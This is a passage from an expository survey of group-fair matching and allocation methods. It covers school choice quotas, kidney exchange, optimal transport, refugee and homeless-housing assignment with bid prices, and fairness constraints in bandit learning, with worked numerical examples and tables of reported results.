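Another remedy is to round the fractional solution and allow small violations of the constraints. Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, prove a bound on these violations. Their algorithm fixes every assignment that is 0 or 1 and solves a linear program for the rest. It drops a group's constraint once few of that group's assignments are fractional, and does the same with each school's capacity. Dropping constraints lets the next solution settle more assignments, and the algorithm repeats these steps until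 it can safely round whatever is left. Rounding cannot move the total under a dropped constraint far, because so few of its assignments were still fractional.

When each student needs one place and belongs to one group, the guarantee has two parameters, α and δ. Each group's total benefit changes by less than α times the largest benefit any of its members could get, and no school exceeds its capacity by more than δ students. The algorithm works for any whole numbers that satisfy

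1/(α + 1) + 1/(δ + 2) ≤ 1/2

| Change in a group's total benefit (in largest individual benefits) | Extra students per school |
|---|---|
| less than 2 | at most 4 |
| less than 3 | at most 2 |
| less than 5 | at most 1 |

These limits do not grow with the number of students. In a group of 500 students whose benefits are between 0 and 1, a change of less than 3 in the total moves the average by less than 0.006. The total number of extra places is also limited. With 50 schools and four groups, it is at most 58 under the first row of the table. But the guarantee is useless for the agency with four people, because four extra people in X would be everyone.

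Grouping students in a second way, such as by income as well as ethnicity, adds another term to the left-hand side. For example, the algorithm could then guarantee a change of less than 5 for every group and at most four extra students per school.

Cembrano and colleagues also prove that no fixed limit on the change in benefits is possible without extra places. In one example, students from two groups stand alternately around a circle, with a one-place school between each pair of neighbours. The schools are alternately good and bad, and each student can attend only the two schools next to them. If no school takes an extra student, everyone must go left or everyone must go right, and either way one group gets all the good schools. A coin toss would give both groups the same chance, but one group would still get no places at good schools. With eight students, one extra place at a good school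 lets four adjacent students go left and the other four go right, so half of each group attends a good school.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how large the violations are in real school systems. It suggests that a planner could also start by allowing no violations and raise the limits gradually, solving an integer program each time. This would find a solution at or before the guaranteed limits, but it could be slow.

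### Costs in place of quotas

*Group Fair Matchings using Convex Cost Functions* (Panda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) replaces quotas with costs. Each place has a cost that depends on how many people it receives from each group, and the planner minimises the total cost while keeping the total benefit above a chosen level. The costs are convex, meaning each additional person from a group adds at least as much cost as the one before. A cost that rises with the number of people from a group discourages over-representation, one that falls discourages under-representation, and a U-shaped one discourages both.

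Suppose the agency adds a penalty of 1 whenever a city receives a second person from the same group. If it requires at least 1.90 expected jobs, it can avoid any penalty by sending one person from each group to each city. If it requires at least 1.92, it has to send both members of group A to X, for a total penalty of 2. This approach has no quota that could make the problem infeasible, which is useful when the planner does not know in advance how many people from each group will apply.

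If the groups are separate or nested, Panda and colleagues can find a whole-number solution efficiently. Its cost exceeds the minimum by no more than the difference between the largest and smallest costs of adding one more person. The solution is exact when every assignment has the same benefit. But if groups overlap freely, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and even approximating the solution is intractable in general. Planners who care about ethnicity, income and disability at once therefore cannot rely on this method.

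### Stability and quotas

When both sides have preferences, a planner usually wants the match to be stable. A match is stable if no person and place would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. In an unstable match, such a pair has a reason to make a private arrangement, and enough of these arrangements can undo the match.

School systems often find a stable match with deferred acceptance, an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each student first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school may drop a student it had kept for one it ranks higher. The process ends when every student either has a place or has no schools left to apply to.

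A group requirement can conflict with stability. Suppose everyone in the agency's example prefers X, and employers in X prefer the people with the best chances there. The stable match sends a1 and a2 to X. To meet the floor of 0.35, the agency sends b1 there instead of a2, although a2 and the employers in X would rather be matched with each other. The agency must either prevent a2 and those employers from making their own arrangement or adopt a weaker definition of stability that ignores pairs whose arrangement would break the floor.

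A quota can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Suppose North school has two places and South school has one. Two majority students, M1 and M2, prefer North, and a minority student, N, prefers South. North ranks M1 first, then M2, then N. South ranks M2 first, then N, then M1. Without a quota, every student gets their first choice.

Now suppose North may admit at most one majority student. It rejects M2, who applies to South. South prefers M2 to N, so it drops N, who has to go to North. N and M2 are worse off and nobody is better off. Kojima (2012) proved that no procedure that always produces a stable match can rule out this kind of harm.

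A reserve avoids the problem in this example. North gives minority students priority for one of its places but lets a majority student have it if no minority student applies. N never applies to North, so M2 keeps the place and everyone gets their first choice. A minority student who uses a reserve can still displace someone, who may then take another minority student's place elsewhere. But a reserve does not force a school to reject students to keep a place empty. Panda and colleagues note that India uses both set-asides and minimum guarantees for disadvantaged groups.

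When couples want two jobs together, a stable match may not exist, even without group requirements. Cembrano and colleagues show that a few extra places can restore stability and keep groups close to a fair solution. With one way of grouping people, each employer needs at most four extra places, the whole market also needs at most four, and each group's total benefit changes by less than five times its largest individual benefit. The match is stable for the adjusted capacities. Nobody knows whether the fractional solution the method starts from can be computed efficiently in general.

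### Fair rankings with unequal results

A match can treat groups unequally even when every college ranks them fairly. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) studies groups that do equally well in each college's ranking but differ in how consistently the colleges rank their members.

Suppose that 30% of each group is above the cut-off at each of two colleges. If the colleges' scores for group 1 are independent, 49% of its members (0.7²) are below both cut-offs and get no place. If both colleges give any one member of group 2 the same score, 70% of that group get no place. Auditing either college alone would show no difference between the groups.

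Castera and colleagues prove that when colleges agree more about the students in one group, cut-offs fall and more students in every group get their first choice. However, more students in that group get no place. The proof covers two colleges, and more than two under symmetry conditions.

Ordinary admission rules can make schools agree more in how they rank students from one group than from another. In Chile in 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had priority at a school because of a sibling, compared with 15.6% of other students. Sibling priority usually applies at one school, so it makes a student's rankings differ more between schools. When colleges all use the same scoring algorithm, their rankings become more similar, and if the algorithm has better data on one group, their agreement will differ between groups. A planner should therefore compare how many people in each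 group end up with no place, as well as how each school ranks them.

### Kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Two such patient-donor pairs can exchange donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. Exchanges can also form longer cycles, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient.

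The planner chooses among cycles instead of individual assignments. Let y_c equal 1 if cycle c goes ahead and 0 otherwise:

maximise the sum of (transplants in cycle c) × y_c

subject to: each pair takes part in at most one selected cycle

This problem does not have the whole-number property even without a fairness constraint. Suppose a programme permits only two-way exchanges, and any two of its three pairs can exchange kidneys. The linear program selects half of each exchange and counts three transplants, but only two are possible, and no lottery over real exchanges can average three. Choosing the exchanges therefore requires an integer program, in which each y_c must be 0 or 1.

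Fairness in this setting often concerns highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems react to most donors. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that guarantees these patients a minimum level of participation. Suppose three easily matched pairs can form a three-way cycle, and a sensitised patient's pair can exchange with only one of them. If the other two cannot exchange with each other, reserving a transplant for the sensitised patient reduces the total number of transplants from three to two.

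The requirement's effect also depends on which pairs hospitals enter in the programme. As Bleistein and colleagues recount, Ashlagi and Roth found in 2014 that hospitals had a reason to match their easy pairs internally and send only the difficult ones to the exchange. If a hospital internally matched the only pair that could help the sensitised patient, no constraint in the exchange could produce a transplant for that patient.

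### Changing a match afterwards

If a planner finds that a finished match favours one group, swapping two people by hand may make the match unstable. The planner could instead adjust the applicants' scores and run deferred acceptance again, but changing one score can start a chain of rejections, as the quota at North did. A small adjustment can therefore change the assignments of people whose own scores stayed the same.

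Singh and Prasad (2026), in *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, study when a planner can adjust scores in this way without retraining the model. Their edit removes some or all of the direction in the model's internal data along which the two groups' averages differ. They prove a limit on how much the edit can change average benefit when all schools rank students in the same order and all students rank schools in the same order. In such a market, the best student gets the best school, the second-best student gets the second-best school, and so on, so a student who moves down a few ranks gets a slightly worse school. North and South did not agree on their rankings, so this limit would not have applied to them.

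Before using an edit, the planner runs a test with three possible results:

- "Out of scope" means that the schools disagree about the order of more than 55% of pairs of students at some tested strength of the edit.
- "Pass" means that some strength closes at least 40% of the gap between the groups' average school quality and keeps at least 90% of the match's advantage over random assignment.
- "Kill" means that the schools agree enough, but no tested strength meets both targets.

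The test gave the expected result in all 30 simulated markets. Singh and Prasad then built three more realistic markets from data on law school applicants, Brazilian exam candidates and speed daters, although they generated the schools in the first two. With a simple factorisation as the scoring model, at least 90% of the trials in each market were in scope. The edit passed in all the speed-dating trials, 70% of the Brazilian ones and none of the law school ones. With two neural networks trained on the same data, every trial was out of scope. A planner who changes the scoring model therefore has to repeat the test.

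Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. None of the realistic markets met the exact conditions of the theorem, so only the trial runs support those passes. In simulated markets that passed, a simple classifier could still separate the two groups perfectly from the edited data. Where most of the difference between groups came from bias, the edit closed 61% of the gap, while rescaling each group's scores to the same average and spread closed 97% with a similar total benefit. The theory also assumes that each school has one place and everyone gets matched, which excludes most real admissions systems.

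### Optimal transport for large populations

In a large market, a planner may care more about the overall pattern of matches than about each person's assignment. Optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, treats the match in this way. Let πᵢⱼ be the share of all matches that pair student i with school j, and let Cᵢⱼ be the cost of that pairing, such as the distance between them. Bleistein and colleagues solve

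minimise the sum of all Cᵢⱼπᵢⱼ + ε × (the sum of all πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ)

subject to: the shares for each student and each school add up to fixed totals, and the shares between student group s and school group w add up to F_sw

The ε term spreads the matches out and makes the problem easier to solve. The targets F_sw are the fairness requirement. For example, if half of the students are from poor families and 60% of these students should attend elite schools, then 30% of all matches should pair a poor student with an elite school.

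The solution method extends the standard Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts with a table that gives more weight to pairings that score better on the objective. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales each row to match the students' totals and each column to match the schools'. Bleistein and colleagues add a step that rescales each block of the table to match its group target. If poor students at elite schools account for 10% of the matches and the target is 30%, this step triples every entry in that block. The extended algorithm repeats the three rescaling steps until all the totals are close to their targets.

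Meeting the targets exactly can raise the cost a lot, so the researchers also tested two looser versions. One adds a penalty for missing the targets. The other learns a new cost function that leads an ordinary optimal transport method to a fairer match. Both gave similar trade-offs between fairness and cost when poor students and elite schools were in two separate clusters. When the poor students lived in a ring around the rich ones, the penalty achieved the same fairness at a lower cost. But a planner can reuse the learned cost function for new students. This was much faster than solving the penalised problem again and kept most of the improvement in fairness.

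The result is still fractional, so the planner has to draw an actual match from it. In the researchers' experiments, a match drawn from a large sample was nearly as fair as the fractional plan, because individual deviations tend to cancel out. With only a few people, as in the agency's example, a draw could miss the targets by a wide margin. The method also minimises total cost without checking whether any student and school would prefer each other to their assigned matches, so it is better suited to a planner who can enforce the assignments than to one who needs both sides to accept them.

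## Assigning people to places as they arrive

Refugee agencies and housing services rarely have the complete list of people that one-off matching requires. People arrive over many months, and the agency must place each one before it knows who will come next. These placements are usually permanent, and the agency must use them to meet any target for a group's average outcome, which it learns only at the end of the year.

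Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, give an example with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of finding a job in location 1 and a 70% chance in location 2. For group B, the chances are 20% and 10%. If the agency sent each person to the best location with room, the first 50 arrivals would fill location 1, whichever group they came from, and about 47.5 people would be expected to find jobs if arrivals were in random order. The largest expected total is 50, but reaching it requires sending all of group A to location 1 and all of group B to location 2, where group B's chances are worse.

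### Bid prices

Airlines have a similar problem when they decide whether to sell a seat now or keep it for someone who might pay more. Their solution, bid-price control, gives each scarce resource a price that reflects its value to later customers. A refugee agency can do the same, although nobody pays the price. It works in five steps:

1. Forecast the year's arrivals, for example by drawing many possible years from past cases.
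2. Solve the assignment problem for these forecast years, including any group requirements. Record the shadow price μⱼ of a place in each location j and the shadow price λ_g of each group's requirement.
3. When a person from group g arrives, estimate their chance of a job pⱼ in each location and compute the score (1 + λ_g)pⱼ − μⱼ.
4. Send the person to the location with the highest score. If it is full, use the location with the most places left.
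5. Subtract the place from the remaining capacity. Some methods also update the prices.

The score comes from moving the constraints into the objective. The agency maximises

total jobs + Σ μⱼ × (places in j − places used) + Σ λ_g × (jobs for group g − jobs required)

Sending one person to location j adds pⱼ to the total and λ_g pⱼ to the group's term, and subtracts μⱼ. These amounts don't depend on where anyone else is sent, so the agency can choose each person's location separately. For any nonnegative λ_g and μⱼ, the maximum of this expression is at least as large as the best total that meets the constraints. The right values of λ_g and μⱼ make this upper bound as low as possible, and a linear program can find them.

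Suppose the agency in the example requires an average chance of 0.15 for group B. The best plan splits each group equally between the locations. The price of location 1 is 0.2, because an extra place there would go to someone in group A and add 0.2 jobs. The price of the requirement is 1, because moving a place at location 1 from A to B gains 0.1 jobs for B and loses 0.2 for A, so each extra job for group B reduces the total by one.

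Everyone in a group is identical in this example, so their scores tie, but in practice people vary. Suppose a member of group B has a 24% chance in location 1 and a 10% chance in location 2. Without the requirement, and with a price of 0.15 for location 1, the scores are 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09 for location 1 and 0.10 for location 2, so this person goes to location 2. With the requirement, the scores are 2 × 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.28 and 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so the person goes to location 1.

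### Three minimum requirements for refugees

Freund and colleagues let policymakers set a minimum average chance of a job for each group, and then maximise total employment subject to these minimums. They study three ways to calculate them:

- The random rule uses the average the group would have if the agency placed people at random, in proportion to each location's capacity. Many countries in effect already do this, so the rule protects groups from becoming worse off.
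- The proportionally optimised rule gives each group a share of every location's places that matches its share of arrivals. The minimum is the best average the group could achieve with those places.
- The max-min rule uses the highest average that every group can reach at the same time.

| Rule | Minimum for A and B | Best total in the example | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | none | 50 | 0% |
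| Random or proportionally optimised | 0.80 and 0.15 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Max-min | 0.20 and 0.20 | 45 | 10% |

The random and proportionally optimised rules give each group the same minimum here only because members of a group are identical. When members differ, a group can gain from sending each one to a location that suits them, so its minimum is usually higher under the proportionally optimised rule than under the random one.

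### Amplified and conservative bid prices

Freund and colleagues' basic algorithm, Amplified Bid Price Control, follows the steps above with fixed prices. They prove that its average employment falls short of the best fair plan's by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of cases. A group's shortfall against its minimum shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's own expected size, so the guarantee is weak for a group of ten people.

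Small groups can fall below the minimum for two reasons. The prices give a group the right average only over many arrivals, so a small group's average can be low by chance. Some locations also fill up shortly before the end of the year. If two of a group's three members arrive then, its average may fall far below the minimum.

The other algorithm, Conservative Bid Price Control, checks whether each arriving person's group is on course to reach its minimum. It adds the group's results so far to a cautious estimate of what its future members could achieve in their best locations. If the sum is too low, the person goes to their own best location, whatever its price. The algorithm also reserves a few places in each location for these people. With enough arrivals, a group's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, whatever the group's size, provided that the minimum is below what the group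 would get if all its members went to their best locations.

These guarantees are too loose to be useful for a single year, so the experiments are better evidence. The Dutch data in the study have 1,543 cases and 35 locations, so the smallest location has at most 1/35 of the places. Even if arrivals are steady, the 95% bound on the amplified algorithm's shortfall in average employment is then above 2, although average employment cannot exceed 1.

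### What fairness cost in the American and Dutch data

The American and Dutch data cover people who arrived in 2016 and could go to any location. One of the largest American resettlement agencies had 1,175 such cases and 27 locations. The researchers divided these cases by country of origin into 26 groups of 1 to 331 cases. They divided the Dutch cases into either ten age bands or seven education levels, and the smallest group had 30 cases. A model estimated each case's chance of a job within 90 days in the United States or two years in the Netherlands. The researchers then simulated 50 years of arrivals by resampling the cases.

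The table shows total employment under the max-min rule, as a share of the best total possible with hindsight and no fairness requirement.

| Method | Dutch age groups | Dutch education groups | American countries of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 46% | 46% | 67% |
| Bid prices, no fairness requirement | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Amplified bid prices | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Conservative bid prices | 95% | 97% | 97% |
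| Best fair plan with hindsight | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Across all three rules, the two fair algorithms lost between 1% and 5%. Ordinary bid prices also lost 1% or 2% because future arrivals are unknown, so fairness accounted for at most about three percentage points of the loss.

The loss can be this small because many people gain almost the same amount from a good location, as in the earlier assignment of four people to two cities.

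With ordinary bid prices, the group furthest below its minimum received less than half of that minimum in several tests. Amplified prices raised this share to at least 91% in the Dutch tests, and conservative prices raised it to at least 92% in the American tests. Under the proportionally optimised rule, the smallest American group missed its minimum 91% of the time with amplified prices and never with conservative prices. Some large groups missed theirs more often with conservative prices, but only by about 2%.

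All these results treat the predicted chances as accurate, so they cannot show whether the groups' actual employment would meet the minimums. The method also requires each person to belong to only one group and does not handle families whose members belong to different groups.

### When a target depends on who else arrives

Under the max-min rule, one person can change every group's minimum. Suppose that 50 people from group A each have a 0.8 chance of finding a job in location 1 and 0.4 in location 2, while 50 people from group B have chances of 0.3 and 0.1. Location 1 has 50 places. Reaching the max-min level of 0.3 requires sending all of group B to location 1, which gives an expected total of 35 jobs.

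Suppose that one person from group C also arrives and has no chance of a job in either location. The highest average that every group can reach is now zero, so the rule no longer protects group B. The best plan then sends all of group A to location 1, for a total of 45 jobs. If the person from group C might arrive in the last week, the agency has to fill location 1 without knowing which plan is right. Favouring group B may lose ten jobs compared with the best plan, while favouring group A may leave group B far below its minimum.

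Freund and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably avoid both errors under the max-min rule. In their guarantees, they therefore compare a group's result with the minimum calculated in hindsight or the average minimum over possible years, whichever is lower. The other two rules are more stable, since changing one arrival shifts the total number of jobs required for a group by at most 1 under the random rule and at most 2 under the proportionally optimised rule. Leximax would also help, because it would still protect group B after fixing group C's result at zero.

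### Housing in Los Angeles

*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) applies bid prices to housing in Los Angeles County. More than 75,000 people there were homeless in 2024, and the county had only about 28,600 permanent housing units for them, many already occupied. Case managers had scored people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. People who scored 8 or more had priority for permanent housing with support services, and those who scored 4 to 7 qualified for short-term rent subsidies. These cut-offs did not depend on how much housing was available or on who benefited from it.

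*Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of homeless young people, kept a system of queues but used past data to decide who joins each queue and which housing each queue can receive. It estimated that exits from homelessness would rise by 7% for Black people and 15% for people under 17.

Tang and colleagues use prices to choose which queue each person joins. From past assignments, they estimate each person's chance of staying out of homelessness with each type of housing and with none. This assumes that the records include everything that affected both the case managers' choices and the outcomes. Each new arrival joins the queue for the option where this chance minus the option's price is largest. Housing goes to the first person in its queue when it becomes available. People with the same recorded characteristics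 always join the same queue.

The researchers consider two kinds of fairness between racial groups. Fairness in allocation is demographic parity for each type of housing, and fairness in outcomes compares the rates at which groups stay out of homelessness. The two requirements change the scores differently:

fairness in allocation: score = chance − price − group adjustment

fairness in outcomes: score = chance × group multiplier − price

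Each type of housing has its own group adjustment, which may be positive or negative. The multiplier works like 1 + λ_g in refugee assignment, because both requirements concern a group's average outcome. The choice between equalising allocation and equalising outcomes matters in Los Angeles. A 2018 report found that racial groups there received supportive housing at equal rates but that Black residents more often returned to homelessness afterwards, a difference that equalising allocation would not have changed.

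The researchers learned the prices from people assessed between 2015 and 2017 and tested them on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. They counted an outcome as positive if the person did not return to a shelter or street outreach within two years.

| Policy | Positive outcomes |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Actual assignments | 59.46% |
| Bid prices, no fairness requirement | 62.53% |
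| Bid prices with fairness in allocation | 62.51% |
| Bid prices with fairness in outcomes | 62.53% |
| Bid prices with perfect foresight | 63.45% |

Assigning people using bid prices raised the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, or about three percentage points, which would mean roughly 500 more people a year. Requiring fairness in allocation reduced positive outcomes by only 0.02 points, and requiring fairness in outcomes did not measurably reduce them. But the tested versions required only that minority groups do at least as well as White people. The policy without a fairness requirement already met this condition for outcomes, so the constraint had little to change. Requiring full equality between groups could reduce positive outcomes more.

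These improvements are also estimates, since nobody has tried the policy. The researchers used models to predict what would have happened under different assignments. They fitted the models to all of the data, including the data used to learn the policy, so the policy and its evaluation may share some errors. The measure of success would also count someone who moved away and became homeless elsewhere as a success.

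In simulations, average waits were 18 days for rent subsidies and 30 days for supportive housing, compared with more than 200 days in the historical data. One reason may be that few people wait under the policy. There was enough housing for only about 23% of people, and most of the others learn on arrival that they will not get any.

### Similar chances for similar people

Group requirements do not prevent an agency from treating two nearly identical people very differently. En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, study people who arrive in batches, such as a week's intake of asylum seekers. For any two people i and j in the same batch, they require

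γ × (expected outcome for i − expected outcome for j) ≤ distance between i and j

A larger γ makes the requirement stricter. The distance must be at least the largest difference between the two people's predicted chances in any one location. So if a model wrongly predicts worse chances for one of them, the requirement allows the agency to treat that person worse.

In one of the paper's examples, two cities have 2,500 places each, and there are about equal numbers of two types of refugees. The first type has a 70% chance of a job in city 1 and 30% in city 2, and the second type has 69% and 31%. Total employment is highest when everyone of the first type goes to city 1 and everyone of the second type goes to city 2, so their chances of a job are 70% and 31%. With γ = 1, the expected outcomes can differ by only one percentage point. The best fair plan is a lottery that sends the first type to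 city 1 with a probability of about 51% and the second type with a probability of about 49%. This lowers total employment by about 1%.

Like the lotteries between groups, this lottery is fair only before the draw, and no method can guarantee similar results afterwards. If two identical people arrive and one place is left, the only way to treat them equally after the draw is to leave the place empty.

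The requirement also does not apply between batches, so an agency could satisfy it by sending everyone who arrives one week to city 1 and everyone who arrives the next week to city 2. Tang and colleagues' policy does not allow this, because it depends only on a person's characteristics.

En and colleagues' algorithm needs no forecast. For each batch, it uses the current prices to find the best set of lotteries that meets the fairness requirement, and then draws the assignments. In its simplest version, it then updates the price of each location:

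new price = old price + step size × (expected places used − the batch's share of places)

If the result is negative, the price becomes zero. In the example, a batch of 100 people has a share of 50 places in city 1. If the lotteries would fill 60 places on average and the step size is 0.001, the price rises by 0.01.

The paper proves that the algorithm's expected regret grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of batches. Regret is the total benefit lost compared with a fair plan made with hindsight. With four times as many batches, the limit on the total loss doubles, so the limit on the average loss per batch halves. The proof assumes that every batch comes from the same population. The paper also proves that the best total with fairness is at least a certain fraction of the best total without it, and that this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/γ.

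The researchers tested the algorithm on survey data from 3,674 refugee families in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, in 50 batches. The table shows expected employment.

| Fairness requirement | Plan with hindsight | Online algorithm | Online loss from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,679 | 2,584 | 0% |
| γ = 0.5 | 2,673 | 2,396 | 7% |
| γ = 1 | 2,647 | 2,376 | 8% |
| γ = 2 | 2,450 | 2,234 | 14% |
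| γ = 4 | 1,974 | 1,946 | 25% |

The paper emphasises that the fair plan with γ = 1 keeps 98% of the best total, but that plan can be computed only after everyone has arrived. An agency that has to decide as people arrive would get a total 8% lower than the online algorithm gets without a fairness requirement. Without the requirement, however, about a quarter of the pairs in the same batch would violate the γ = 1 fairness condition.

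### How failures show in the prices

If one group arrives late, the locations that suit it at first use less than their share of places. An algorithm that updates its prices may then lower the prices of those locations, so other people take the places, and the prices rise too late when the group arrives. The agency can notice the problem from this fall and rise in prices. If prices are fixed, it has to compare the places used with the number it expected to use by that date. Reserving places for late arrivals helps in both cases.

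*Rare groups.* A group that did not appear in the forecast has no price for its requirement. Freund and colleagues suggest using older data or sending its members to their best locations. If a group appears in only a few forecast years, its price may change a lot when the agency draws a new set of forecasts. Such a change is a sign that the price is unreliable and the group needs the conservative algorithm.

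A wrong forecast can set a location's price too low, so that the location fills ahead of schedule or its queue keeps growing, or too high, so that places stay empty. Freund and colleagues tested this by applying prices from 2015 data to the 2016 arrivals in their actual order. In the American data, ordinary bid prices achieved 92% of the best total, down from 99% in the simulations. Conservative prices with the max-min rule achieved 89%. The wrong forecast therefore reduced the total more than the fairness requirement did, and the combined loss of 11% was well above the 5% in the simulations.

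Solving the whole problem again after each arrival works when the only limits are on places, but with group requirements the new problem may have no solution. The agency may already have given away the places that a group needs to reach its minimum, and it cannot take them back. En and colleagues' algorithm avoids this because its fairness requirement applies to each batch separately, but for the same reason it cannot guarantee a group's average over the year.

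## Bandits and fairness while the system is still learning

The refugee and housing agencies could estimate each person's chances from past cases. A new programme has no such records, so it has to try its options on people to find out which ones work, and some of those people get an option that turns out to be worse. Fairness then also depends on which options the programme tries and who gets the worse ones.

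### The bandit model

A bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is a model of repeated choice among options of unknown value. In each of T rounds, the decision-maker picks one of k options and observes the reward of that option only. Suppose a city sends each housing repair to one of several contractors, and the reward is 1 if the contractor does the job properly and 0 otherwise. Contractor j does a fraction μⱼ of its jobs properly, but the city does not know μⱼ. Learning regret is the reward lost over time compared with always taking the best permitted action. If every choice is permitted, then

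regret after T rounds = sum over all rounds of (highest μ − μ of the contractor chosen)

If the best contractor has a rate of 0.9, sending ten jobs to one with a rate of 0.5 adds 4 to the regret. The rates stay fixed in this model, unlike in restless bandits, where the options change over time.

To compare contractors, the city computes a confidence interval for each one, a range that very probably contains the true rate. For n jobs and an error probability of δ, a standard formula is

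share of jobs done properly ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 5%, the interval extends 0.14 on either side after 100 jobs and 0.07 after 400.

A common algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end. A high upper end means the option is either good or little tested, and testing it narrows the interval. UCB's worst-case regret grows roughly in proportion to √(kT), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. However, UCB gives the next job to a contractor with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9 rather than to one with an interval of 0.75 to 0.85, even though the second contractor has the better record.

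### Never favouring a worse option

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, propose a rule against this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold in every round, for every pair of options i and j:

P(choose i) > P(choose j) only if μᵢ > μⱼ

The rule protects the options, which may be people, such as loan applicants. It reduces the decision-maker's reward only because the decision-maker has to learn each μ. One who already knew every μ could always choose the best option and would never favour a worse one.

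Suppose contractor Ash has an interval of 0.5 to 0.7 and contractor Birch has one of 0.6 to 0.8. The intervals overlap, so either contractor could be the better one, and the city must give them equal chances of getting each job. A third contractor, Cedar, has an interval of 0.3 to 0.45. Cedar is almost certainly worse than both, so the city may drop it.

Suppose Elm also bids and has an interval of 0.42 to 0.55. Elm's interval overlaps Cedar's, so the two must have equal chances. It also overlaps Ash's, and Ash's overlaps Birch's. All four contractors must therefore have the same chance, even though Birch is almost certainly better than Cedar.

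Joseph and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning in every round. It finds the option whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, then keeps that option and any others connected to it by a chain of overlapping intervals. It permanently drops the rest and picks at random among those it kept.

With k options and T rounds, the regret of this algorithm grows roughly in proportion to √(k³T), which is k times UCB's rate. With ten options, the average loss per round becomes small only after well over 1,000 rounds, whereas the number of rounds UCB needs is proportional to k.

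Joseph and colleagues prove that no algorithm that follows the rule can avoid this dependence on k. In their hard case, the true rates rise in steps of 1/(3k), and neighbouring options often have the same rate. Telling two rates apart takes on the order of 1/(difference)² observations, which is k² for each option here. Until then, the algorithm must divide the rounds equally among all k options, so the whole process takes on the order of k³ rounds. With many options, a random pick has an average reward of about 1/2 during this time, while the best option has an average reward of at least 2/3.

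The fairness rule can slow learning much more when the decision also depends on people's features. A lender that sees k applicants in each round may favour one over another only if it is sure that the first is more likely to repay, so it needs a model that either predicts accurately or signals that it cannot predict yet. If the chance of repayment is a linear function of the features, the number of rounds needed to learn grows polynomially with the number of features. If people repay only when they meet every condition in an unknown list, it can grow exponentially, although this problem is easy without the fairness rule.

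The rule also equates merit with the measured reward. If the reward is a biased measure, as medical costs were in the care programme, the rule lets the system favour people whom the measure overrates.

### Applying the rule to everyone who might arrive

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies platforms that choose, for example, which creator's video to show each viewer. It requires its fairness rule to hold for every kind of viewer who could arrive, including rare ones. This uniform fairness raises the worst-case regret from order log T to order log² T when rewards are linear in the viewer's features. Both rates are much lower than √T because the paper assumes that near-ties between creators are rare and that each creator is clearly the best choice for some viewers.

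The extra factor comes from viewers for whom two creators are almost equally good. If the platform's estimates have an error of about ε, it must choose at random whenever two creators' values differ by less than about ε. The share of such viewers is proportional to ε, and each random choice loses at most about ε in value, so the expected loss per round is of order ε².

Without the fairness rule, the platform can act on its best guess, and ε² is of order 1/t after t rounds, which sums to log T over T rounds. With the rule, the platform must go all T rounds without favouring a worse creator, with probability 1 − 1/T. This requires wider intervals, with ε² of order (log T)/t, so the sum becomes log² T. Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm meeting the same requirement can achieve a lower order of regret. Constants aside, the extra factor of log T is about 9 for 10,000 rounds and 14 for a million.

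Sellers and creators may also manipulate the ratings and clicks that the platform learns from. Zhang and Wang show that a small amount of manipulation can make a constant fraction of decisions unfair without changing the order of the regret. If two creators are equally good, always showing the same one does not lower the platform's rewards, so a platform that monitors only its rewards would not notice the unfairness. Their robust version explores more and waits longer before favouring anyone. Its regret is of order log² T + C, where C is the total manipulation it has to withstand.

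### Guaranteed minimum shares

A minimum-share constraint guarantees every contractor some work, which none of these rules does. Suppose three contractors have success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and each must get at least 20% of the jobs. The best permitted policy gives the remaining 40% to the best contractor, who then gets 60% of the jobs, and the average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80.

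| Shares of the jobs | Average reward | Loss per round against the unconstrained best | Loss per round against the best permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.90 | 0 | not permitted |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

If regret is measured against the best unconstrained policy, it grows in proportion to T for every permitted policy, because each always loses at least 0.10 per round. Even a city that learns perfectly would then appear to fail, as would one that never learns. If regret is measured against the best permitted policy, the average loss shrinks to zero for the city that learns perfectly but stays at 0.07 per round for the city that never learns.

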